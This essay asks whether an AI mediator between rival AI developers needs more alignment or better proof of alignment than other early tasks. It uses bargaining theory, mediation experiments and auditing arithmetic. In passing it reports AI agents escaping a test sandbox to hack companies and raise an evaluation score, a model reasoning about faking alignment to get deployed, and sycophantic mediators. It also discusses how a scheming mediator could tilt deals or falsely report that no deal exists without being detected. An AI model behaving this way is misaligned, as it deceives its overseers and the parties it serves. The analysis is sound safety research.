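# Does AI mediation need more alignment than alignment research, cyber defense or forecasting?

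## The four tasks and what it means to trust an AI with them

In AI mediation, an AI system helps two or more parties reach an agreement. It hears each party, often in confidence, and proposes terms that any of them can refuse. Some people who plan for very capable AI want to use mediation for agreements between rival states, or between AI companies, about how fast to build AI and under what safeguards. They see mediation as a possible "early transformative task", a job for the first very capable AI systems that would by itself make the arrival of stronger AI safer. Research on making AI trustworthy, defense against computer attacks, and forecasting are older candidates for that role. It is an open question whether an AI mediator would have to be more trustworthy than an AI doing one of those jobs, or whether people would only need better proof that it is trustworthy.

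Suppose two rival AI developers would each accept a pause in training new models, but neither dares to say so. The leader would accept a pause of up to four months. The challenger wants at least two, because anything shorter is not worth the trouble of opening its data centers to inspectors. Any pause from two to four months would suit both companies. Negotiators call this range the zone of agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Each company's limit is its reservation value, the worst deal it would accept. The challenger would hold out for four months if it knew the leader's limit, and the leader would offer only two if it knew the challenger's, so both keep their limits secret. If both companies confided in an AI, it could see the overlap and propose three months. It would also hold each company's most useful secret, and if it favored one company, the other might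 sign a poor deal and never find out.

The real companies have already overcome part of this problem. In July 2026 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described developers who thought that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that none of them could risk slowing down alone. By the end of November they were openly asking for limits, so their willingness is no longer secret, but their terms still differ. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei suggested a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued instead for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with each lab proving its safeguards before it crosses the next threshold. These are opening positions, and nobody can tell from them what either company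 would settle for.

A mediator could help with the hidden terms, but it would do less about the temptation to cheat afterwards. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players know which joint outcome is better and each still gains by defecting, so finding the deal does not make the players keep it.

An AI mediator would need to be skilled. It would also need to be aligned, which means that its aims and conduct match what its users want. A highly skilled AI can still be badly misaligned. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, in what Axios called an autonomous effort to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The agents had plenty of skill, but they used it to break into companies when the people running the test wanted only to measure it.

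A harder kind of failure is scheming, which means behaving well under observation in order to pursue other aims later. Sammy Martin's *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) recounts a test in which evaluators at Apollo Research told an early OpenAI reasoning model to put one goal above everything else. In a scenario about urban development, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should pick the strategy its overseers favored during testing, so that they would deploy it and it could then work toward its own goal. Apollo set up the situation to provoke this, as Martin notes, so the result is little evidence of how often it would happen unprompted, but it does show why good conduct in a trial is weaker evidence than it looks.

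### Choosing first tasks by how little alignment they need

If nobody knows how to align a powerful AI completely, one response is to ask less of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the alignment problem, proposed this in *Minimality principle* (2017) for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level ability or better. He said it should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the AGIs built soon after it from destroying the world. He measured a plan's danger by the thinking it demands of the AI rather than by how risky its physical steps appear. An AI that looks for strategies within one field worries him less than one that searches every field at once. He wanted wide searches to be rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission.

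Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment, explains why a limited job might be easier to make safe than open-ended rule by an AI. The AI can ask its users questions before and during the work, it needs only enough power for the job, and the job ends. Describing one task safely may also be simpler than describing everything people value. The entry claims only a modest gain, from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult", and warns that the people who give the orders keep a powerful tool and the temptation to misuse it.

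Mediation fits this standard awkwardly. A mediator outputs a page of proposed terms, which is physically about as harmless as an output can be. But one of the limited designs Arbital lists is an AI that barely models human minds, though it might understand matter well enough to invent nanotechnology. A mediator has to model minds to work out what people want and what they will accept. If the risk depends on the kind of thinking a task requires, drafting a compromise could be riskier than it looks.

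Wei Dai's *AI Safety "Success Stories"* (2019) compares five routes to a good outcome and rates each on several dimensions, including how hard the necessary safety work would be. Dai rates that difficulty "very high" for an AI that takes over the world and runs it according to human values, "medium" for a tool used for one decisive act, and "low" for a research assistant. He says the ratings are subjective and asks whether the research assistant is really as attractive as his table makes it seem.

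The other route that he rated "low" is more relevant to mediation. In it, fairly safe and limited AIs cure diseases and solve technical problems while researchers take their time over the hard parts of alignment. It is the only one of the five that assumes strong global coordination, and Dai found it very attractive if that could be achieved. He treated coordination as a condition that the world either meets or fails to meet, whereas the case for mediation starts from the idea that AI might help to meet it.

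Dai's question about research assistants was still being debated in 2022. Ought's *Prize for Alignment Research Tasks*, a call that year for examples of research work that AI could take over, quotes the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Paul Christiano in favor of the idea and Yudkowsky against it. Yudkowsky thought that AI good enough to do the important part of the research would already be dangerous. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he extended the objection to every modest first task. He argued that the world needs a "pivotal act", a deed large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world, and that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform one. He also argued that an agreement among all the powerful actors to hold back would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

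If he is right on both points, looking for tasks that need little alignment is mostly a waste of time. The second point seems weaker to me, because a delay has value if people can use it, which depends on how hard the remaining work is.

In 2024, Martin dropped the requirement for a single decisive act. His "high-impact tasks" are many separate jobs that each lower the overall risk from AI somewhat. The examples in *How difficult is AI Alignment?* range from cyber defense, strategic prediction and vaccines against bioweapons to self-replicating nanotechnology, and also include tasks that automate alignment research. They don't include mediation. Martin also observes that people who expect alignment to be hard tend to think only drastic tasks would suffice, while people who expect it to be easier are content with modest ones. Disagreements about the right first task are therefore often disagreements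 about how hard alignment is.

### The four tasks

In mediation, the AI looks for terms that rivals could all accept. For example, an AI mediating between Anthropic and OpenAI over their November 2026 proposals might privately ask each company which parts of the other's plan it could tolerate. It might then suggest a 60-day pause that begins only when a model crosses an agreed threshold.

In alignment research, the AI helps make other AI systems trustworthy. In one of the sample tasks that Ought published, the AI proposes a new way to get a model to report what it knows, then looks for flaws in its own proposal.

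Cyber defense means finding and repairing weaknesses in software before attackers use them. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit flaws that had been in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. Defenders want a model's ability to find flaws, but it comes with the ability to exploit them.

A forecasting AI estimates what will follow from a decision. A government might ask it how a rival would respond to a three-month halt in training. Martin's version of the task calls for a superhuman and "trustworthy" predictor of the long-term consequences of political and corporate decisions, so it already includes some demand for trust.

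### The alignment bar and assurance

The alignment bar of a task is how reliably an AI's aims and conduct must match what its users want before they can safely give it that task. Some rough arithmetic shows what moves it. Say that the task is worth B to the users when the AI does it as they wish, and that the AI goes against their wishes with probability p. The users catch a fraction c of those failures in time and lose only the benefit. Each failure they miss costs them L. Handing over the task then pays when

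(1 − p)B > p(1 − c)L, or equivalently p < B / (B + (1 − c)L).

If a missed failure does 99 times as much harm as a success does good, and nobody can check the work, the AI can fail at most once in a hundred tries without doing more harm than good overall. If checks catch nine in ten failures, it can fail about once in eleven tries. Real cases are more complicated, mainly because a scheming AI would choose to fail where the checks are weakest.

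Assurance is the evidence that lets a particular person or state conclude that an AI meets the bar. What they have grounds to believe about p may differ from its true value. If an AI fails once in a thousand tries, but a government that has seen no good evidence puts the figure at one in five, that government would be sensible to refuse it.

Evidence that one party has about an AI also does not automatically reach others. In August 2026 the auditing organization AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see, while Google kept the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, hidden from AVERI. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that the method relied partly on attestation, in which hardware provides cryptographic proof of which program it is running. AVERI graded the answers and reported to Google in confidence, and nobody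 published a safety score. So two organizations learned something about Gemini without giving up their secrets, but a third would have learned only that such a test is possible. AVERI also still had to trust Google for part of the process.

The question "does mediation need more alignment?" is therefore ambiguous, because "more alignment" could mean better aims or better proof that the aims are good. A mediator might need no better aims than a good research assistant and still need far better proof, because the people who must accept the proof distrust each other and perhaps the company that built the AI. Better training alone would not resolve that distrust.

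### Four questions to put to each task

1. What skill does the task need? The kind of skill matters as well as the amount, since an AI that is good at reading people can do different harm from one that is good at reading code.

2. How can people check the output? Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* is most hopeful about research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and treats the more conceptual kind as a later and harder step. The same distinction applies outside research. Some outputs come with a test that anyone can run, and others leave the user to judge whether an argument is sound.

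3. Who has to trust the AI? It may be one company that built the system and can study it for months, or it may be a foreign government that has never seen the inside of it. The answer decides whose beliefs about p count, and whether a single doubter can stop the whole thing.

4. What does an unnoticed failure cost? In the July break-in, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Fortune (2026). That failure left traces, and the victim had reason to look for them. Where a failure leaves none, the loss depends on how far people act on the bad output before anything gives it away, and on whether they can still undo what they did.

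## How an AI mediator works and how capable it must be

The skill a mediator needs depends on what it does at each step. The clearest example is an existing system, the Habermas Machine, built by researchers at Google DeepMind. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who held that rational people would agree if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used it to help small groups of British adults write joint statements on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The participants never spoke to each other. Each dealt privately with the machine, an arrangement mediators call a caucus.

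### One round of mediation

An AI mediator starts by interviewing each side privately. In the experiments, each participant had five minutes to write down an opinion, and the average opinion was 65 words long. A mediator between the two AI developers who might each accept a pause would need far longer. It would have to learn each company's limit on the length of the pause and how much the company cares about length compared with the other terms, such as who may enter its data centers.

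The mediator then models each side's preferences and searches for terms. In the Habermas Machine, one language model reads what a person wrote and predicts how that person would rank any proposed statement. A second language model drafts many candidate statements, for example 32. The first model ranks these drafts on behalf of each participant, and an ordinary voting rule picks the winner before any real person sees a draft. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, this simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the approval its statements received.

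When a dispute involves several issues, the mediator mostly searches for trades. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) gives an example. A buyer thinks an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey and wants a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. Both sides divide 100 points among the issues. The buyer puts 57 points on getting the refund and 14 on keeping their review of the seller up. Sellers put an average of about 39 points on refusing the refund and 30 on getting that review taken down.

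Suppose they split the money evenly and the buyer's review stays up. The buyer gets 28.5 points for half the money and 14 for keeping the review, or 42.5 in total, and the seller gets 19.5 for half the money. If the seller instead pays in full and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gets 57 points and the seller gets 30. Both do better, but two angry people may never notice this deal, because each would have to give up something completely.

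The mediator now shows its best draft to the parties, who criticize it in private, and then revises it in response. Participants in the Habermas experiments preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64 and 68 percent of the time. Each party then accepts or refuses the revised draft. The British volunteers lost nothing by refusing, but a rival who refuses reveals information. If the challenger turns down a three-month pause, the leader can guess that the challenger needs more than three months, or wants to appear to.

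Parties can also lie to the mediator. If the leader will accept at most four months and the challenger needs at least two, a mediator that splits the difference proposes three. If the leader claims that its limit is three, the mediator proposes two and a half, which is better for the leader. If the challenger also lies and claims to need three and a half, the stated limits no longer overlap. The mediator then reports that no deal exists, although both parties would accept anything from two to four months. Economists have proved that, without an outside subsidy, no procedure can completely remove the temptation to lie and still find every worthwhile deal. Careful design can only make lying rarely worth the risk, or make it hard for a party to know when lying would help.

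### Four jobs that go by the name of mediation

People who want AI to help rivals cooperate often have several different jobs in mind, and the jobs need very different amounts of trust.

A facilitator interviews the members of a group, maps where they disagree and suggests wording or next steps. It holds candid opinions that could embarrass the people who gave them, and it has some power over what the group discusses. This job is the closest to practical use, because the Habermas Machine already does a version of it and language models are good at digesting many conversations at once. The main technical worry is that people will lie to the system or hide instructions to the model in their answers.

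A deal-finder does what the pause example describes. It may talk to the parties themselves or to their delegates, which are AI systems that each negotiate for one party. It holds every party's reservation value and chooses which deal within the zone of agreement to propose, so it has considerable influence over who gains most. People could try this today on small matters, such as the temperature of a shared office. But the computer security needed to protect a government's reservation value does not exist yet, and nobody knows how to make a delegate that reliably serves its user's real interests when flattering the user would be easier.

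An arbitrator comes in later, when the parties disagree about whether someone has broken a deal. It gathers evidence from both sides and rules, and in some designs its ruling releases money from escrow. It holds whatever records the dispute is about, and it has much more power than a mediator because the parties promised in advance to obey it. Current models can read a contract and explain a ruling, but they struggle with conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. No one can yet show that a model is neutral enough for high-stakes rulings.

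A confidential monitor checks whether a party is keeping its word. An AI company might let one read all its training records and tell a rival only whether the company had trained a model above an agreed size. This role involves the most dangerous secrets and the power to clear or accuse a party. It is also the furthest from being usable, since a dishonest company could give the monitor a complete set of fake records. AVERI's confidential test of Gemini covers only a small part of the job.

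A pause between rivals would probably need both a deal-finder and a monitor. Experiments so far have tested only facilitation and some deal-finding, so they provide no evidence about how an AI would perform at ruling on disputes or inspecting data centers.

### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups of six and gave one member of each group the mediator's job. These mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The lead was small, and the human mediators were amateurs who worked without the round of criticism. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds summed up the group's opinions.

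The machine also seems to have changed some minds. Group members' positions were more similar after AI mediation than before it, which did not happen when people simply exchanged views. The first drafts gave minority opinions weight about in proportion to their numbers, but the revised drafts gave them more. That might be welcome in a citizens' assembly, but in a negotiation it would favor one party without anyone having asked for it.

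*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators without human participants. Claude Sonnet 4 played every party in six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, in areas such as health care and environmental policy. GPT-4.1 mediated in two versions, a generic one with simple prompts and a "social" one that looked for misunderstanding, anger, bad reasoning and failed communication before deciding whether to speak. GPT-4.1 also judged how far the parties agreed at each point. The figures below are the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, between the first ten turns and the last ten. For each style of bargaining, the researchers ran every exercise five times with each mediator and five times with none.

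| Style of the simulated parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No assigned style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The social mediator made the biggest proportional difference when parties were competing, which is encouraging for mediation between rivals. But parties who avoided difficult topics did better without a mediator. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt an agreement that is forming by itself. They also had GPT-4.1 rate how well each intervention addressed the problem, and found practically no correlation (0.01) between that rating and whether agreement rose afterwards. They say this is partly because some parties are stubborn and partly because good mediation often brings hidden disagreements into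 the open. The ratings may also be a poor measure of good mediation.

Whether people would open up to such a system is a separate question. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, Bergen and Kraus (2026) studied the private conversation that comes before a negotiation. They asked 38 students to prepare for a quarrel between roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty talked for eight to ten minutes with a system built on GPT-4o, and 18 talked with professional human mediators. Average trust in the mediator rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the humans. The AI was better at inferring what the students wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 against the humans' 0.95.

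The AI was also too agreeable, affirming what the student had said in 37 percent of its messages, about twice the human rate. Students attached slightly more importance to their own demands after talking to it, and less after talking to a human. Bergen and Kraus then rewrote the prompts, and affirmation fell to 17 percent in a second trial with 22 students. Trust still rose, from 3.00 to 3.41, but with so few students the rise could easily have been chance. No negotiation followed either trial, so it is unknown whether the preparation would help anyone reach a deal.

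Hale and Gratch did let the dispute run to its end, with 164 people playing the jersey seller against GPT-4o as the buyer. A version of GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, human novices mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. A smaller model read each new message and rated the need to step in from one to ten, and the larger model wrote a message when the rating was above seven. The AI proposed a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the novices. The novices' attempts were often vague, such as a reminder that both sides would have to compromise, while the AI spelled out packages like a full refund in return for the jersey and a neutral update to both reviews.

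The effect on outcomes is less certain. The AI's advantage in joint gains seemed to grow with the room for trades, but this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Disputants walked away in 47 percent of the AI's cases, 58 percent of the novices' cases and 54 percent of cases without a mediator, but these differences could well be due to chance. Disputants expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages, but not reliably less after the novices'. However, a language model scored those emotions, and its scores for fear and sadness barely matched human readers' judgments.

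### From volunteers to rival states

These experiments differ greatly from a negotiation over AI development. The seller in the jersey dispute could gain at most three dollars beyond the basic payment. The mediators in that study, human and AI, could also read the preferences both sides had entered, so neither side had to tell a stranger its real limits, the step rivals would find hardest. Tessler and colleagues list good faith among the conditions their method needs. Governments employ people to bargain in less than good faith, and a government that expected to face an AI mediator would study the model for weaknesses before the talks began.

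The agreements also differed. The British volunteers endorsed a paragraph that nobody then had to act on. An agreement to pause training binds people who took no part in negotiating it, and it has to hold for months while each side watches for cheating. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues point out that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy between the parties, which have little chance to develop in a caucus.

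Some of the experimental results probably still carry over, because summarizing long positions, drafting text and spotting trades across several issues are the same activities whatever the subject. A mediator between states would also need technical knowledge, such as how much computing power a company could hide from inspectors, but the parties' own experts could supply much of that. Researchers have barely tested whether an AI mediator can resist clever liars.

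### The skill is in modeling people

This evidence suggests that mediation needs only modest general intelligence, and that skill at modeling people matters more. The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a model that was already dated when the experiments appeared. After training on people's rankings of statements, Chinchilla predicted their preferences better than a much larger and newer model without this training. The other experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, none of which is still at the frontier.

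But that skill may be a reason to worry. Kumar and Garrabrant, in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), argued that developers of very capable AI should be wary of systems that model human preferences and thinking, mainly because the work of such systems is harder to check. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a city, and officials inspect the plan. If the AI knows a great deal about transit and little about people, a plan that looks good to the officials is probably good. If the AI also knows what officials tend to approve of, it may have found a plan that only looks good, so their approval is weaker evidence that the plan is good. They compare this with a student who prepares for an exam by studying old exams instead of the subject, so that as the student gets better at exams, a high score becomes a less reliable sign of how much the student knows.

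Their other reason is that a bug in a system that knows what people fear and how they make mistakes can do harm that depends on that knowledge, while a bug in a system that knows nothing about people may produce nonsense. They write that human modeling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

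This objection fits mediation unusually well. Kumar and Garrabrant's example of a human model is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, and the preference model inside the Habermas Machine is nearly that. The people who judge a mediator's proposal are also the people it has just interviewed and modeled. This may not matter much for a joint statement on the voting age, because the group's approval is more or less the goal. But two companies that approve of a pause when they sign it may be dissatisfied with it a year later.

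The objection is weakened by the difficulty of avoiding human models, which Kumar and Garrabrant concede. They thought an AI trained in an artificial virtual world would be less likely to acquire a human model than one trained on human writing, and developers train all of today's language models on human writing. An alignment research assistant built on such a model therefore understands people too. Keeping it out of mediation would not remove that knowledge, although it would avoid training the system to use it to bring people to agreement.

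The other is that developers can keep human modeling out of part of the job. If the parties' own staff assign points to each issue, as in the jersey dispute, a short conventional program can find the best trades, and anyone can read its code. The language model would then only help each side work out its points. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants what the system predicts about their preferences, so they can correct it. Rivals could each be shown only the predictions about their own side, which would still catch some unintended mistakes. The drawback of using points is that officials would have to put numbers on things they may prefer to leave vague, perhaps even among themselves.

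### Does modest skill lower the alignment bar?

If mediation needs only a modestly capable AI, it may also need less alignment. A weak model is less able to carry out a hidden plan, and people have a better chance of noticing if it tries. In the earlier arithmetic, p falls and c rises, and both make it easier to hand over the task.

But the loss from an undetected failure, L, depends on the secrets the mediator holds and what the parties do with its proposals, and hardly on how intelligent the mediator is. A model doesn't need to be very intelligent to leak a reservation value or favor whichever side writes more persuasively. The flattery in Bergen and Kraus's first trial involved no planning, but it may have made the students more stubborn.

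A weak model may also be easier to trick. Suppose that in a hundred negotiations, a strong mediator would scheme in two and be deceived by a party in one more, while a weaker mediator would never scheme but would be deceived in four. In this made-up example, the weaker mediator fails more often. Using a weaker mediator helps only if scheming is the main risk.

There is reason to think that scheming will not be the main problem at first for mediation tools built soon. Many useful tools could run on models not much stronger than present ones, whereas effective scheming would require considerably more capable models. The milder misalignment of weaker models looks much like incompetence, which developers find and fix all the time. On this view, the more urgent danger is a person tampering with the mediator.

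Agreements between AI developers become most valuable when AI is advancing fastest, and by then much stronger models will exist. The parties must either rely on a mediator that is several generations old or switch to a newer model, for which scheming is a much more serious worry. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents suggests that the gap between the capability that makes a model useful and the capability that makes it dangerous may already be narrowing, although a break-in is different from a long deception.

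One answer is for the parties to give the same negotiation to a cheap older model and a strong newer one, then investigate wherever their proposals differ. A scheming newer model would have to keep its proposals close to the older model's, or explain the gap to people who were checking for differences. The experiments give this idea some support, since models that are now old handled the low-stakes disputes in them well enough to be useful.

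Comparing the two models would work better for some parts of the job than for others. If the old model interprets a company's position as "at most four months" and the new one interprets it as "at most three", someone can ask the company which is right. Proposals are harder to compare because honest mediators can make different ones. If the old model proposes two and a half months and the new one proposes three and a half, both within the zone of agreement, the disagreement alone doesn't show whether either model is favoring a side. The newer model will also sometimes find a good trade that the older one missed, which is the reason for using it, and the comparison would flag that trade just as it would flag one that unfairly favored a side. The comparison also doesn't help if a stronger AI elsewhere has learned to manipulate the old model, because the weakness that led people to trust that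 model would then make the system vulnerable.

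## Why a mediator's proposals are hard to check

An unfair proposal from a mediator can look the same as a fair one. Suppose A and B have to divide 100 units of something both want, such as time on a shared computing cluster. A will accept 30 units or more and B will accept 20 or more, so A's share can be anything from 30 to 80. Giving each their minimum leaves 50 units, and splitting those evenly gives A 55 and B 45 in total. A mediator that has been told both minimums proposes 60 for A and 40 for B. Both sign because each gets well over their minimum.

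B could try to check the proposal by assuming that the mediator split the surplus evenly and working backward. A share of 40 for B would then mean that A's limit was 40, which is plausible as far as B knows. A could do the same calculation and conclude that B would have settled for 10. Both conclusions are wrong, but the parties could only discover this by comparing limits, and they used a mediator because neither wanted to reveal its limit. Even after signing, each would have a reason to misstate its limit, because it would expect to bargain with the other again. If they came back every year with the same limits, the mediator could propose 60 every time without either party complaining.

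People do overlook disadvantages of this kind. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI delegates buy and sell their belongings. In two of the four runs, each person was randomly assigned a strong or a weak model as their delegate. The strong model got better prices as both buyer and seller. In one case, it sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weak model got $38 from the same buyer. Yet people rated the two models' deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Even after seeing the results of all the runs, 11 of the 28 employees who had been represented once by each model ranked the run with the weak one higher. These were delegates rather than mediators, and the sums were small.

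A tilt might show up over many deals. Honest proposals won't all land on the even split, because deadlines, side issues and misjudgments push them one way or the other. Say that these deviations have a standard deviation of 15 units, and that the mediator adds a steady 5 units in A's favor. An auditor who accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the tilt, needs

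n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 15 / 5)² ≈ 71

comparable deals, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard statistical values for those two percentages. A tilt of 2 units would take about 440 deals. If the mediator tilted by 5 units in only one negotiation out of ten, perhaps the most important one, the average would shift by half a unit and the auditor would need about 7,000. Two rival AI developers might sign a handful of agreements in a decade.

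The auditor must also know the parties' true limits, which may not be stable. When Hale and Gratch asked people to restate their preferences after the jersey dispute, the new rankings agreed only moderately with the old ones (an average correlation of 0.58), although people earned a bonus for getting what they had first said they wanted. They may have changed their minds during the argument or never had firm preferences. Whether an auditor finds a bias toward one party could therefore depend on which set of answers the auditor uses.

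People can also reasonably disagree about what division is fair. The 60–40 proposal gives each party exactly twice its minimum, so the mediator could reasonably defend it on that ground if a party complained. The parties can rule out that defense by agreeing on a standard before the talks begin, but they will still need someone who knows both parties' limits to apply it.

### When the mediator reports no deal

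An AI mediator could prevent an agreement, for example to spare its developer a pause, by falsely reporting that the parties' limits did not overlap. The parties couldn't detect this from the failure alone, because honest mediators also miss deals that both parties would accept.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some of these failures are unavoidable. They considered a seller with one object and a possible buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but only a range of values it might have for the other, and the two ranges overlap. When both sides act in their own interest, no procedure can achieve three goals at once: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, neither side expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to put in money.

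The theorem covers every possible set of bargaining rules, so a cleverer mediator can't get around it. Under any rules, a mediator could ask each side in confidence what the item is worth to it, then make the moves that side would have made itself. The result would be the same, and neither side would gain by lying, because the mediator already bluffs on its behalf. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to show that no procedure of this kind finds every worthwhile trade.

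In their worked example, the object is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 to each side. Under one of the best possible procedures, both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. A self-interested seller asks for two-thirds of the object's value to them plus $25, and a self-interested buyer offers two-thirds of its value to them plus $8.33. If the object is worth $50 to the seller and $70 to the buyer, the seller asks for about $58 and the buyer offers $55. They don't trade, although any price between $50 and $70 would have benefited both.

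In general, they trade only if the object is worth at least $25 more to the buyer than to the seller. Seven out of 16 worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable, so the traders still capture about 84 percent of the possible gains. For the failed trades to happen too, an outsider would have to contribute about $17 per negotiation, which is as much as the two traders could together gain on average.

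Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out how a broker who controlled the trade would make as much money as possible from it. This broker would allow a sale only if the object was worth at least $50 more to the buyer than to the seller, so three-quarters of the worthwhile trades would fail. Under the best procedure, 28 percent of all negotiations end in a sale, compared with 12.5 percent under this broker. An auditor who knew how the values were distributed could tell the two apart after several dozen negotiations, but would learn almost nothing from a single failure.

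The theorem has exceptions. If each side's value can be only one of two amounts, say $1 or $4 for the seller and $0 or $3 for the buyer, a fixed price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. Other exceptions, according to *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, involve large numbers of buyers and sellers or a third party that covers any shortfall. Neither is a good fit for two rivals negotiating a pause. Deals with many parts face the same obstacle, and *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives international agreements as an example of such deals.

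For simple deals, though, the parties may not need a mediator that holds secrets. In *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, Kang and Vondrák (2019) calculated that if someone announces a price of $50 in the same example and each side answers yes or no, the traders capture 75 percent of the possible gains. That is only about nine percentage points less than under the best procedure. Neither side reveals its value or gains by lying, and both can see the price. Kang and Vondrák also proved that a price set at the average value captures at least half of the possible gains if both sides' values come from the same distribution.

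If the length of a pause were the only issue and outsiders knew roughly what length would be a compromise, a public proposal of "three months, yes or no" might therefore achieve much of what a mediator could. When the parties can trade length against inspections and thresholds, there are far too many packages to vote on one by one, so a mediator that knows what each side cares about can add more.

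### Why full explanations can backfire

Requiring a mediator to explain its proposals could make them easier to check but also make the mediator less useful, because some of its usefulness comes from what it leaves out. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator who can only recommend terms to two hostile states with an arbitrator who can enforce them. In the paper's model, the mediator prevents as many wars as the arbitrator because its recommendations conceal part of what the states told it.

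In one case that fits their model, two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of that. Each state has a 40 percent chance of being strong and a 60 percent chance of being weak, and only that state knows which it is. If equals fight, each can expect 40. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state can expect 60 and the weak one 20. A strong state that doesn't know its rival's strength can therefore expect 52 from war, so it would refuse an even split of 50 each.

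The mediator privately asks each state whether it is strong, and then follows a rule that both states know:

- If both are weak, it proposes 50–50.
- If only one is strong, it proposes 60–40 in favor of the strong state three times out of four, and 50–50 the fourth time.
- If both say they are strong, it proposes 50–50 three times out of eight. Otherwise it withdraws, and they fight.

The withdrawals discourage weak states from pretending to be strong. A weak state that does so may get 60, but it risks a war against a strong rival that would leave it with 20. The mediator also occasionally proposes an even split between unequal states, so a strong state offered 50 can't tell whether its rival is weak or strong. Both are equally likely, so the strong state can expect 50 from fighting, the average of 60 against a weak rival and 40 against a strong one, and it has no reason to refuse the proposal.

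Under this rule, 10 percent of disputes end in war. An arbitrator who could enforce terms could not lower that share, even with the best rule, which would give the strong state 57.5 against every weak rival. If the states had to declare their strength to each other openly, about 13 percent of disputes would end in war under the best arrangement in which they told the truth.

Now suppose that a strong state demands a full explanation of a 50–50 proposal, and the mediator truthfully replies that the other side is weak. Knowing this, the strong state would rather fight for 60 than accept 50, so the deal would fail. Once weak states learned that the mediator would reveal their weakness, they would have more reason to lie to it, which would make later deals harder to reach.

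The rule also makes a failed negotiation even less informative, because a mediator that is doing its job honestly can withdraw when both sides would have accepted a deal. For example, two strong states would both prefer 50 to the 40 they can expect from war, and the mediator knows this when it withdraws.

The states can safely know the rule, as long as the confidential answers and the outcome of each random choice stay secret. So it may make more sense to check a mediator's procedure beforehand than to demand reasons for each proposal. That works well for a three-line rule but badly for a language model, because nobody can yet tell from its weights how it will treat a particular dispute. Randomness also makes a mediator's bias harder to detect. It could propose the even split more often when A is the strong state than when B is, and each proposal on its own would still be one that the rule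 allows.

The model relies on the strong assumptions that the mediator is unbiased and keeps its promise to withdraw. Hörner and colleagues argue that if nobody can hold the mediator to that promise, mediation may work no better than direct talks. An AI trained to help people agree might keep looking for a compromise when it ought to quit, and weak parties would then learn that they could bluff safely.

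The value of confidential mediation also depends on what the parties are hiding. In this model, states hide how likely they are to win. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in confidential mediation over direct talks when states hide how much they would lose by fighting. AI developers have both kinds of secret. A company's hidden technical lead is more like military strength, because it affects what its rival would get if the talks failed. The revenue the company would lose in a pause is more like the losses from fighting. Confidential mediation therefore looks more valuable when a company is hiding its lead than when it is hiding how much revenue it would lose.

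### Is the parties' consent enough?

The parties' right to refuse does limit the damage a bad proposal can do, while many failures in other kinds of work have no such limit. In the 100-unit example, the worst proposal B would accept is 80–20, which leaves B no worse off than having no deal. As long as B knows its own limit and understands the terms, a biased mediator can take B's share of the gains but can't push B below that limit through the proposal alone, though it could still do so by leaking B's secrets.

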